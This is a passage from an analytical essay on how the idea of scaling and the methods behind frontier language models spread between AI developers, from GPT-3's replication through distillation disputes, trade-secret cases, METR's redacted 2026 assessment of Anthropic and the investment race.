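OpenAI had held back its own results too. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI delayed the paper by about four months. A staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying publication was one of the things OpenAI could do out of concern about AGI, though a few months hardly counted. The wait was tense because "it's really costly if someone releases their paper" first. Fear of a race therefore delayed publication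 by months rather than years, while fear of losing the credit was a reason to publish sooner.

### What counts as copying?

Gordin points out that American forecasters often failed to say whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so people who all said "five years" could be predicting different things. "Copying GPT-3" is similarly vague. DeepMind had a better model seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders could use a model of similar size from AI21 Labs through an online service after about 15 months. Researchers could apply for the weights of a similar-sized model after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B.

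Meta explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which Cottier counted as the first successful replication. On 14 tests used for both models, OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average, which just met his standard. Cottier later commented that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. By a strict standard, perhaps nobody replicated GPT-3 in those two years, although several developers surpassed it. A developer with the money to train such a model had little reason to reproduce an old one exactly.

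### What held the others back?

Compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by engineering skill. Data and ideas held them back little, because data cost far less than compute and developers had published most of the necessary methods. Cottier is 85% confident that, in the two years after the paper, only companies with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning had publicly built such models, sometimes with universities or governments.

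Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier concludes that they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and improved predictably with scale. This supports what Gwern had argued about the same two laboratories.

Some developers acted sooner than others. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So some people at DeepMind, including at least one from OpenAI, already believed in scaling before the GPT-3 paper. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether doing so would have been a priority.

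Cottier based his account of motives largely on his own judgement and on conversations or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. His cost estimates are also uncertain, but the difference in cost between the first model and the later one is large.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
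| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Estimates of the cost of GPT-3's final run range from $5 million to $33 million, with Gwern's figure of about $5 million at the bottom. Much of the fall in cost came from newer chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Developers had also published more methods and tools by then, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a program for splitting the training of one model across many chips.

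Cottier calculated that anyone who followed Chinchilla's advice could match GPT-3 with about a third of its compute. This overstates the saving, because he used Chinchilla's original formula, with the error that Epoch AI later found. Under the corrected formula, GPT-3's predicted loss is about 2.01. A model with 40 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens would reach the same loss with

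6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

about 60% of GPT-3's compute. Better recipes and data cut the requirement further. In February 2023 Meta reported that a 13-billion-parameter version of its new model, LLaMA, beat GPT-3 on most tests.

Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for compute, because a team on that budget would have had to make almost no mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models would have been enough.

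### How long could OpenAI have stayed ahead by saying nothing?

Cottier also estimated how early GPT-3 was. He combined three guesses about when the field would otherwise have expected such a model. Extending the average trend in training compute gave a date 25 months later. Allowing for the fact that the largest models run well ahead of the average gave two months. A remark by a researcher who had trained large models suggested about a year. He weighted these at 30%, 50% and 20%:

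0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

The result depends heavily on the weights, and he gives a range of 5 to 17 months. He thought that without OpenAI's papers, somebody else would have discovered the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 in about six months. His best guess is also that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months. With a six-month delay, DeepMind would have had Gopher in June 2021, 13 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Both six-month estimates have ranges of 1 to 18 months, so we can only say that not publishing might have gained OpenAI something like a year.

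This estimate leaves out what OpenAI would have lost by keeping GPT-3 secret. It could not have sold the model without drawing attention to it, because customers did the most to publicize it. Cottier found that publicity sped up the development of similar models more than any other factor. Most of that publicity came after people began posting examples from OpenAI's online service on Twitter, rather than when the paper appeared.

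OpenAI kept the model private because outsiders would find it expensive to recreate. Shevlane reports that some researchers who worried about advanced AI considered the paper a greater risk than the model, because it persuaded others that large amounts of compute and data would give impressive results.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing a model

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI on the chat service Discord in July 2020, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. The group published a large training dataset, the Pile, at the end of that year, and then a series of models. The largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022.

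Many people told EleutherAI that releasing a large language model was dangerous. The group's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021) replies that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper. "The only secret was that it was possible," it says. Wiener had made the same argument in almost the same words. OpenAI had expected a lead of about six months at best, and well-funded organisations were already building similar models.

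EleutherAI's other main reason was safety research. Some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models, and researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that size were evidently safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived. The group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

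It also argued that people should build defences against machine-written propaganda rather than hope to keep the tools scarce. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said that cheap models of this type were part of an "inevitable trend", whether or not EleutherAI released one.

The argument about well-funded organisations held up, but several of EleutherAI's examples were weak evidence for it. Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG came before GPT-3 and were at most a tenth of its size, and Switch Transformer and Wudao 2.0 got their huge parameter counts from many small experts. The group also claimed that if volunteers with donated compute could build a GPT-3, "just about anyone can", but the volunteers didn't manage it. GPT-NeoX-20B used less than a third of GPT-3's compute, all of it provided free by CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test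 its new hardware. Black told Cottier that with more chips they probably could have replicated GPT-3, though he later put the chance at 40–50%.

The strongest reply to EleutherAI is that a model can be expensive to build even when developers know it's possible, and that open releases lower the cost. *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of Cottier's study, estimates by how much.

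| What a developer publishes | Estimated saving for a developer copying GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Training settings | 8% of the total compute |
| Training code | two months for EleutherAI, two weeks for Meta |
| Training data and the code to prepare it | four weeks for EleutherAI |

These are guesses with wide ranges, but Meta's use of part of the Pile to train OPT-175B is at least one clear case of such help. Cottier calls the general pattern a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes it easier for others to build the next model. He advises developers not to release large new datasets.

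But the savings go mainly to developers well behind the leaders. Cottier is 90% confident that publishing training code years after GPT-3 would speed up the top laboratories by no more than a month, since they already had their own code. So EleutherAI's releases probably did little to speed up the leading laboratories, the danger that worried most of its critics in AI safety. The releases did more to widen the group of people who could train and modify such models, for good or ill. The amount of safety research they made possible matters just as much for judging the decision to publish, but Cottier's estimates don't cover it.

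### Published early, believed late

Scaling was never much of a secret. The idea could be stated in one word, and Baidu and OpenAI had both published evidence for it before GPT-3, but other people could read that evidence without acting on it.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern recalled that many researchers had first dismissed the GPT-3 paper as a disappointing result from a wastefully large model. Six months later it had won a best-paper award, and people were saying they had expected it all along. By 2022 people considered the result boring because anyone could obviously do better with a bigger model. Several organisations had trained their own GPT-3s, and DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. Yet Gwern still called scaling "a minority paradigm", which most researchers ignored or disliked.

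He also predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which he has since called his most important mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he calls its popularity a "Sputnik moment". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023 and put the combined laboratory to work on a competitor.

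In 2020 Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race towards models a hundred times larger that also learned from images and video and acted as agents. In October 2025 he added a note to the essay answering "Roughly, yes." That may give GPT-3 too much credit, since he wrote in other notes that it took ChatGPT to panic the large companies. The dates suggest that the two had different effects. Laboratories had begun to copy GPT-3 well before ChatGPT, with models such as Gopher, PaLM and the Chinese ones. Their parent companies reorganised around the idea after ChatGPT came out.

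Wiener's argument depends on a demonstration that nobody can dismiss, such as an atomic explosion. Test scores in a paper are easier to doubt, and a sceptic in 2020 could reasonably see GPT-3 as an expensive way to get moderate gains. Believing the results wasn't enough to reproduce them either. EleutherAI's founders were convinced by July 2020, within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, but by the end of 2022 they still hadn't trained a model of that size because they were short of chips, much as the Soviet bomb programme had been short of uranium.

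## What do developers keep secret now, and does it stay secret?

By 2023 every large AI developer was scaling up its models, and the idea was no longer worth hiding. But a rival could still gain a lot from the recipe, the many choices that determine how good a model a developer can train with a given amount of compute. The GPT-3 paper had given the model's size, training data and compute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, withholds all of these, along with the architecture, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

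The same report does share some scaling results. One graph shows loss falling along a power law, and OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The graph measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the law held but not how much compute OpenAI used. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for withholding details, though he expected safety to become the bigger one. Asked why OpenAI had stopped sharing its research, he said that "flat out, we were wrong" to share it.

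### What the recipe contains

Developers now withhold their models' architecture, including how many experts a model has and how the router assigns tokens to them. They also withhold how they choose and filter training text, which Epoch AI suspects is behind most of the measured gain in efficiency, and the training tricks that save compute. Cotra notes that Anthropic has sometimes called these tricks "compute multipliers". Amodei wrote in January 2025 that leading developers regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and very occasionally of about 10.

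Two months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million were only "a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. His figure is plausible, since a multiplier of 1.2 cuts the cost of a $600 million training run to $500 million. The same multiplier would have saved only $2 million on GPT-3's final run, which cost about $12 million. A trick is worth more to a developer that spends more on compute, so scaling made such tricks worth guarding.

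More recently, developers have also kept their reinforcement learning (RL) tasks secret. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, ability scores still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Much of the progress therefore came after pretraining, where RL tasks and methods matter most. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

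Companies that sell access to their models also guard the weights. A thief with the weights could run and modify the model, but would not know how to build the next one. In the regulatory filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary that cites this passage, points out that no outsider can check the original start date. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

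### What is a stolen method worth without chips?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for guarding methods in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputes. He thought that AI labs protected their secrets no better than an ordinary start-up, and that stealing their methods could be worth as much as having 10 or 100 times more chips. He considered protecting methods more urgent than protecting weights, because researchers were already inventing the techniques for human-level AI, while the weights of such a system did not yet exist.

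A stolen method multiplies the effective compute of whatever chips the thief already has. Suppose a follower's methods are a third as efficient as the leader's, and the leader's effective compute grows 25-fold a year (about 4 times from chips and 6 times from methods). The follower's delay in months is then

12 × ln(gap in effective compute) / ln 25.

| Follower's chips, compared with the leader's | Months behind with its own methods | Months behind with the leader's methods |
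|---|---|---|
| The same number | 4 | 0 |
| A tenth | 13 | 9 |
| A hundredth | 21 | 17 |

The stolen methods save about four months in every row, but only the follower with as many chips as the leader catches up. If the lead depends on compute, developers have little to fear from a thief without chips. Theft matters a great deal if the lead depends on methods, because the efficiency gap would then be much larger than threefold. On the same assumptions, Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 would save roughly 9 to 17 months.

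Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, so a secret of that kind is less useful to a developer with few chips. But better methods are the only way for a developer who can't buy more chips to increase its effective compute, so that developer has the strongest motive to look for them, by research or by theft.

### From o1 to R1

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it published charts of the model's scores but not the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

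The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1's preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The method was plain RL on problems with checkable answers. One version, R1-Zero, was given no human-written examples of reasoning during this training, yet its score on the mathematics contest AIME rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1.

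OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, but 23 months passed before researchers could apply for the weights of a similar-sized model. Although OpenAI hid the method behind o1, anyone could download a comparable model four months later. That model probably came sooner because by 2024 several developers already had the chips, the engineers and a strong base model. They lacked only evidence that the approach worked, which OpenAI's announcement supplied. This fits Wiener's view that a demonstration gives away the most important part of a secret.

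Secrecy probably gave OpenAI a longer lead than those four months, though. Reuters reported in November 2023 on Q*, a forerunner of o1, so OpenAI had been working on the approach for at least ten months before the public saw the result.

### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can give a developer some of a leading model's abilities without access to the model's weights or training method, and with much less compute than the leader used. A company that sells access to a model can't fully prevent distillation, because the outputs are what customers pay for.

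Days after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. DeepSeek responded in a *Nature* paper that September, saying it had not deliberately distilled other models when pretraining R1's base model, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those pages dated from before o1's release, and o1's reasoning was hidden anyway. Distillation may therefore have improved the base model, but it is an unlikely source of R1-Zero's reasoning.

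Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The last column below roughly compares the total number of tokens, assuming 1,000 per exchange, with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Size compared with that pretraining set |
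|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | about 1/100,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | about 1/4,400 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | about 1/1,100 |

These amounts are far too small to replace pretraining. Post-training needs much less data, so MiniMax's total could have made a real difference there, while DeepSeek's probably made a small one. Anthropic described how it traced the accounts but did not release the records, so outsiders can't confirm who was behind them. The counts also don't show how much any company's model improved.

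American companies have had similar disputes with each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. The two companies still published safety tests of each other's models that month.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using its Capabilities Index. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may have narrowed by less than the difference between them.

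ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares countries instead, which is related because Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models. It finds Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The article calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader, and counts distillation as only one form of it. Chinese developers also adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and train on the same RL tasks and specialised datasets at lower cost. They learn from researchers' blog posts and word of mouth, and may benefit from espionage.

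Followers therefore gain about seven months from the leaders' work. At 25-fold growth a year, that equals a factor of about 6.5 in effective compute, a little below the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. That factor includes followers' gains from every channel, most of them legal, so his range looks too high for theft alone. But a thief with a leader's complete recipe might gain more than any follower has so far.

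All these estimates compare released models, and the leaders have stronger ones that outsiders can't use. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Measuring the gap from the release date would miss those four months. The delay also gave followers less time to learn from Mythos, and ChinaTalk argues that longer delays might preserve or even widen the true gap.

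### Trade secrets in court

Courts have punished the theft of files more readily than the spread of know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had taken thousands of pages from Google while planning his own company in China. The documents described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres, not how to train a particular model. Such secrets would be valuable even if compute decided everything, because they help a company get more computation out of the chips it can buy.

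Elon Musk's company xAI had less success against OpenAI. It sued in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets about the Grok models. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described what departing employees did but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself.

California law makes this kind of case harder for employers to avoid because it bars most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Researchers aren't allowed to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer months of work. Lawsuits like xAI's may deter people from copying files, but they can do little to stop that knowledge from spreading.

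### Two disclosures in late 2026

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic before publishing its assessment of the company on 5 November 2026, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

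METR had seen the history of Anthropic's efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, its training compute, its spending on AI agents and records of which staff contributed to which advances. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted all of these, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A competitor could use such data to decide which lines of research to pursue and which to drop. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish called the causes of the speed-up commercially sensitive and said that sharing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

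Both of McCandlish's reasons lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Anthropic was also two weeks from its stock market listing. The safety reason makes sense on its own terms if the speed-up came mainly from methods, because developers who already have chips could use those methods at once. It would make much less sense if the speed-up came from compute, but METR was confident that it did not.

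The redactions also hide information the public would need to judge the danger. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report, says METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public learned this only because METR had also seen the private version. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full METR report, which would inform the government without informing competitors.

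By contrast, OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses on 22 November, which developers usually guard closely as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki wrote in the announcement that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

A competitor could quickly use the test results OpenAI published. Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same data and got a loss of 0.819. That was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a Japanese news report. Other competitors would need the test data, a sample of OpenAI's own code, to make the same comparison.

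A competitor can also learn something from the figures much like the message on the grain of rice. After the disappointments of 2024, it might have doubted that better pretraining was still worth the money, and OpenAI's curve is strong evidence that it is. But OpenAI did not publish the compute, data or methods behind the curve. Anthropic withheld how its own models had sped up, which would help a competitor more than OpenAI's disclosure of how far its models had come.

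Anthropic soon published its own loss curve, as Mowshowitz had urged in his post on OpenAI's figures. Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind".

Outside evaluators now see more than the public does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. The six still have no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models.

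## Did belief in scaling speed up the race between developers?

Developers could copy the idea of scaling for free, but acting on it was expensive, and each increase in compute cost more than the last. Those who believed in scaling had to raise far more money than research laboratories usually need. To get it, they made promises to investors and customers that were hard to keep without moving quickly.

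### The compute emails of 2017

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit show that Sutskever largely changed his mind about the importance of large computer clusters. In February 2016 he told Musk that they mattered less than ideas. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that a laboratory could use a cluster to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and that the second use produced 95% of progress. He explained that until recently nobody could spread one experiment over many machines, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, and he thought the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

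A month later he proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, for at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought $10 billion would be enough to build AGI. That is about 830 times the cost of the first purchase. He also advised OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras.

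Sutskever still believed that several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the experiments in 7 to 10 days. This is close to the weak scaling hypothesis, in which compute mainly helps people discover the right algorithms. So OpenAI's leaders were already seeking billions of dollars before they were committed to the strong version, and anyone who held the weak version had much the same reason to do so.

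### How OpenAI raised the money

OpenAI was a non-profit, and donors were unlikely to give that much. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, but the team refused, and he left the board in February. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

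In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that investors could buy into, controlled by its non-profit. OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to scale much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for compute, staff and supercomputers. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI also repeated its promise to merge with another developer rather than race it, even if investors got nothing.

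Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In the table, the first row of investors' limits comes from OpenAI, and the rest come from a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*.

| Investment | Limit on returns | Largest possible payout |
|---|---|---|
| First investors, 2019 | 100 times | depends on the amount |
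| Microsoft, 2019: $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Microsoft, 2021: $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| Microsoft, 2023: $10 billion | 6 times, rising 20% a year | $60 billion at first |

If the 20% compounds, the last limit doubles about every four years, so it would restrain Microsoft less and less.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI mainly out of fear of Google. Nadella and Scott (2019) discussed the deal in an email exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, less than six weeks before OpenAI announced it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, admitted that he had dismissed the big AI laboratories while they were competing at games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, even with the design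 in hand. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in machine learning scale. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded Scott's email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

OpenAI needed investors to pay for compute, and those investors eventually needed it to sell products. In March 2019, OpenAI said it would focus exclusively on developing technology, not commercial products. In July, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft invested $1 billion rather than the $2 billion its board had approved partly to push OpenAI to commercialise, and later made $100 million in revenue a condition of its next $10 billion. The lawyers were arguing a case against both companies, but OpenAI clearly did become more commercial. Its products did more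 than any paper to draw in rivals.

### What developers spend now

Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called Microsoft's $1 billion investment "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion in one year on data centres, chips and other infrastructure.

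| Company | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI | up to $88 billion |

Amazon spends $10 billion, Sutskever's estimate of the cost of building AGI, about every 17 days. The comparison is slightly unfair because these companies also buy hardware to serve customers. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in.

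Anthropic's commitments are even larger relative to its size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts them at about $895 billion, almost all for compute, equipment leases and data centres. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. The total equals about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

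*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei had described the danger of this in February 2026. A data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, so a developer must commit the money before it knows what its revenue will be. If revenue has been growing tenfold a year and arrives a year later than forecast, the company has a tenth of the income it planned for. "Then you go bankrupt," he said, and he accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" into purchases whose risks they didn't understand. Scaling laws predict how good a model will be, but they don't help a developer forecast when customers will pay for it.

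Buying too little compute is also costly. In the third quarter, demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss. So part of the 2026 spending responds to demand for existing models, and would make sense even to an executive who expected no further gains from scale.

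### Does fear of being copied make developers hurry?

Some people at OpenAI thought that if rivals could copy scaling, any lead would be short and the company should use it immediately. Three extra months of testing would use up half of a six-month lead over rivals who are already working on the same thing, but only an eighth of a two-year lead.

This assumes that rivals are already working toward the same result. If they start only when they see it, a developer loses nothing by waiting, because its lead starts to shrink only at release. Fear of copying is then a reason to stay quiet. GPT-3's history has some evidence for both cases. DeepMind had begun scaling language models before the GPT-3 paper, but Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up similar models.

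OpenAI's leaders tended to assume that somebody else would develop AI anyway, even before they believed in scaling. In May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The belief in scaling didn't create this motive, but it showed OpenAI what winning would cost and suggested that richer companies could win simply by paying.

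The clearest evidence that fear of copying affected decisions is an email Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, when Stability AI was giving away Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The email, quoted by Willison, was about giving away a small model with GPT-3's ability to discourage rivals and their funders. A start-up can't charge much for something OpenAI offers for free, so investors will expect lower returns from it. This can only slow down rivals that depend on outside money, which they needed mainly for compute.

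Altman was right that someone would soon build such a model. Meta announced LLaMA less than five months later. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time and released no open-weight language model until August 2025, so we can't know whether the plan would have deterred anyone.

In texts from the same year, quoted by Heath, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then a senior executive, also wanted OpenAI's technology to reach as many people as possible, to keep the company's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing a release within weeks just because Stability AI was about to publish something similar.

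ChatGPT may be another case. Willison quotes a 2023 Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. It reversed course that November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and tools like Stable Diffusion made AI suddenly popular. Only the second reason involves competitors.

OpenAI also produced some of its own rivals. They included Anthropic, Musk's xAI, and Inflection, co-founded by Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor and board member. Sutskever wrote in October 2022 that he felt betrayed by Hoffman. In the same exchange, Altman suggested that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a soft promise not to fund competitors. Keeping GPT-3 secret would not have stopped these rivals, because they didn't need to learn from a paper that scaling worked.

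### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic initially tried not to speed up the race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company said it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI abilities, and was releasing Claude now because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had the impression from Amodei that Anthropic was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

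Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot delayed the public release of such a product by about half a year at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic probably lost the chance to be first with a product that later had hundreds of millions of users. A developer that holds back can delay the race only until another developer catches up.

The commitment, if there was one, did not last. Someone who asked Anthropic about it in 2024 reported that the company said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 was noticeably better than any model available when it came out. By 2026 Anthropic was telling investors in its prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the same prospectus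 that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone, although in September Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it must build leading models to study their dangers and influence how others handle them. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes this as the central paradox of the prospectus. OpenAI made the same argument in its 2018 Charter. The difficulty in both cases is that a company that needs to be near the front for the sake of safety has to match its rivals' pace, which adds to the pressure on them.

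### Would the race have started anyway?

People have argued since 2020 about how much OpenAI sped up the development of large models. Some, including Gwern, think it brought them about years earlier, because nobody else with the resources was trying. Others think rival companies would have built them gradually anyway, because models were already growing and hardware was getting cheaper. Nvidia and Microsoft had each trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 without needing a theory of intelligence, apparently in large part to test their own software.

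The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Gwern accepts that scaling would have happened eventually. He thinks it takes both money and conviction, so as the price falls, less convinced people can go ahead. His example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Many companies could have paid for it years earlier, but he thinks nobody bothered until the compute cost only about $1,000.

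Cottier's figures allow a rough estimate of how long such a wait would have been for GPT-3. Meta's equivalent of GPT-3's final training run, a little over two years later, cost about a seventh as much, so the price halved about every ten months. A developer willing to risk half as much as OpenAI could have trained the model about ten months later, and one willing to risk a tenth as much would have waited nearly three years. Cottier's own estimate is that GPT-3 came 5 to 17 months early, which would fit rivals who were nearly as willing to spend as OpenAI.

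Scott's email, written a year before GPT-3, is good evidence that ordinary commercial incentives were pushing Google towards scale. Google was already making money from larger language models. Scott reported that one measure of its search engine's answers had just jumped by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT, and that Gmail's suggestions were getting "scarily good". But the email also supports Gwern, because Scott blamed the limited ambitions of Microsoft's own AI teams as well as its infrastructure. Sutskever had estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had 100,000 GPUs, about 170 times as many as OpenAI, so a lack of chips at Google can't explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 first.

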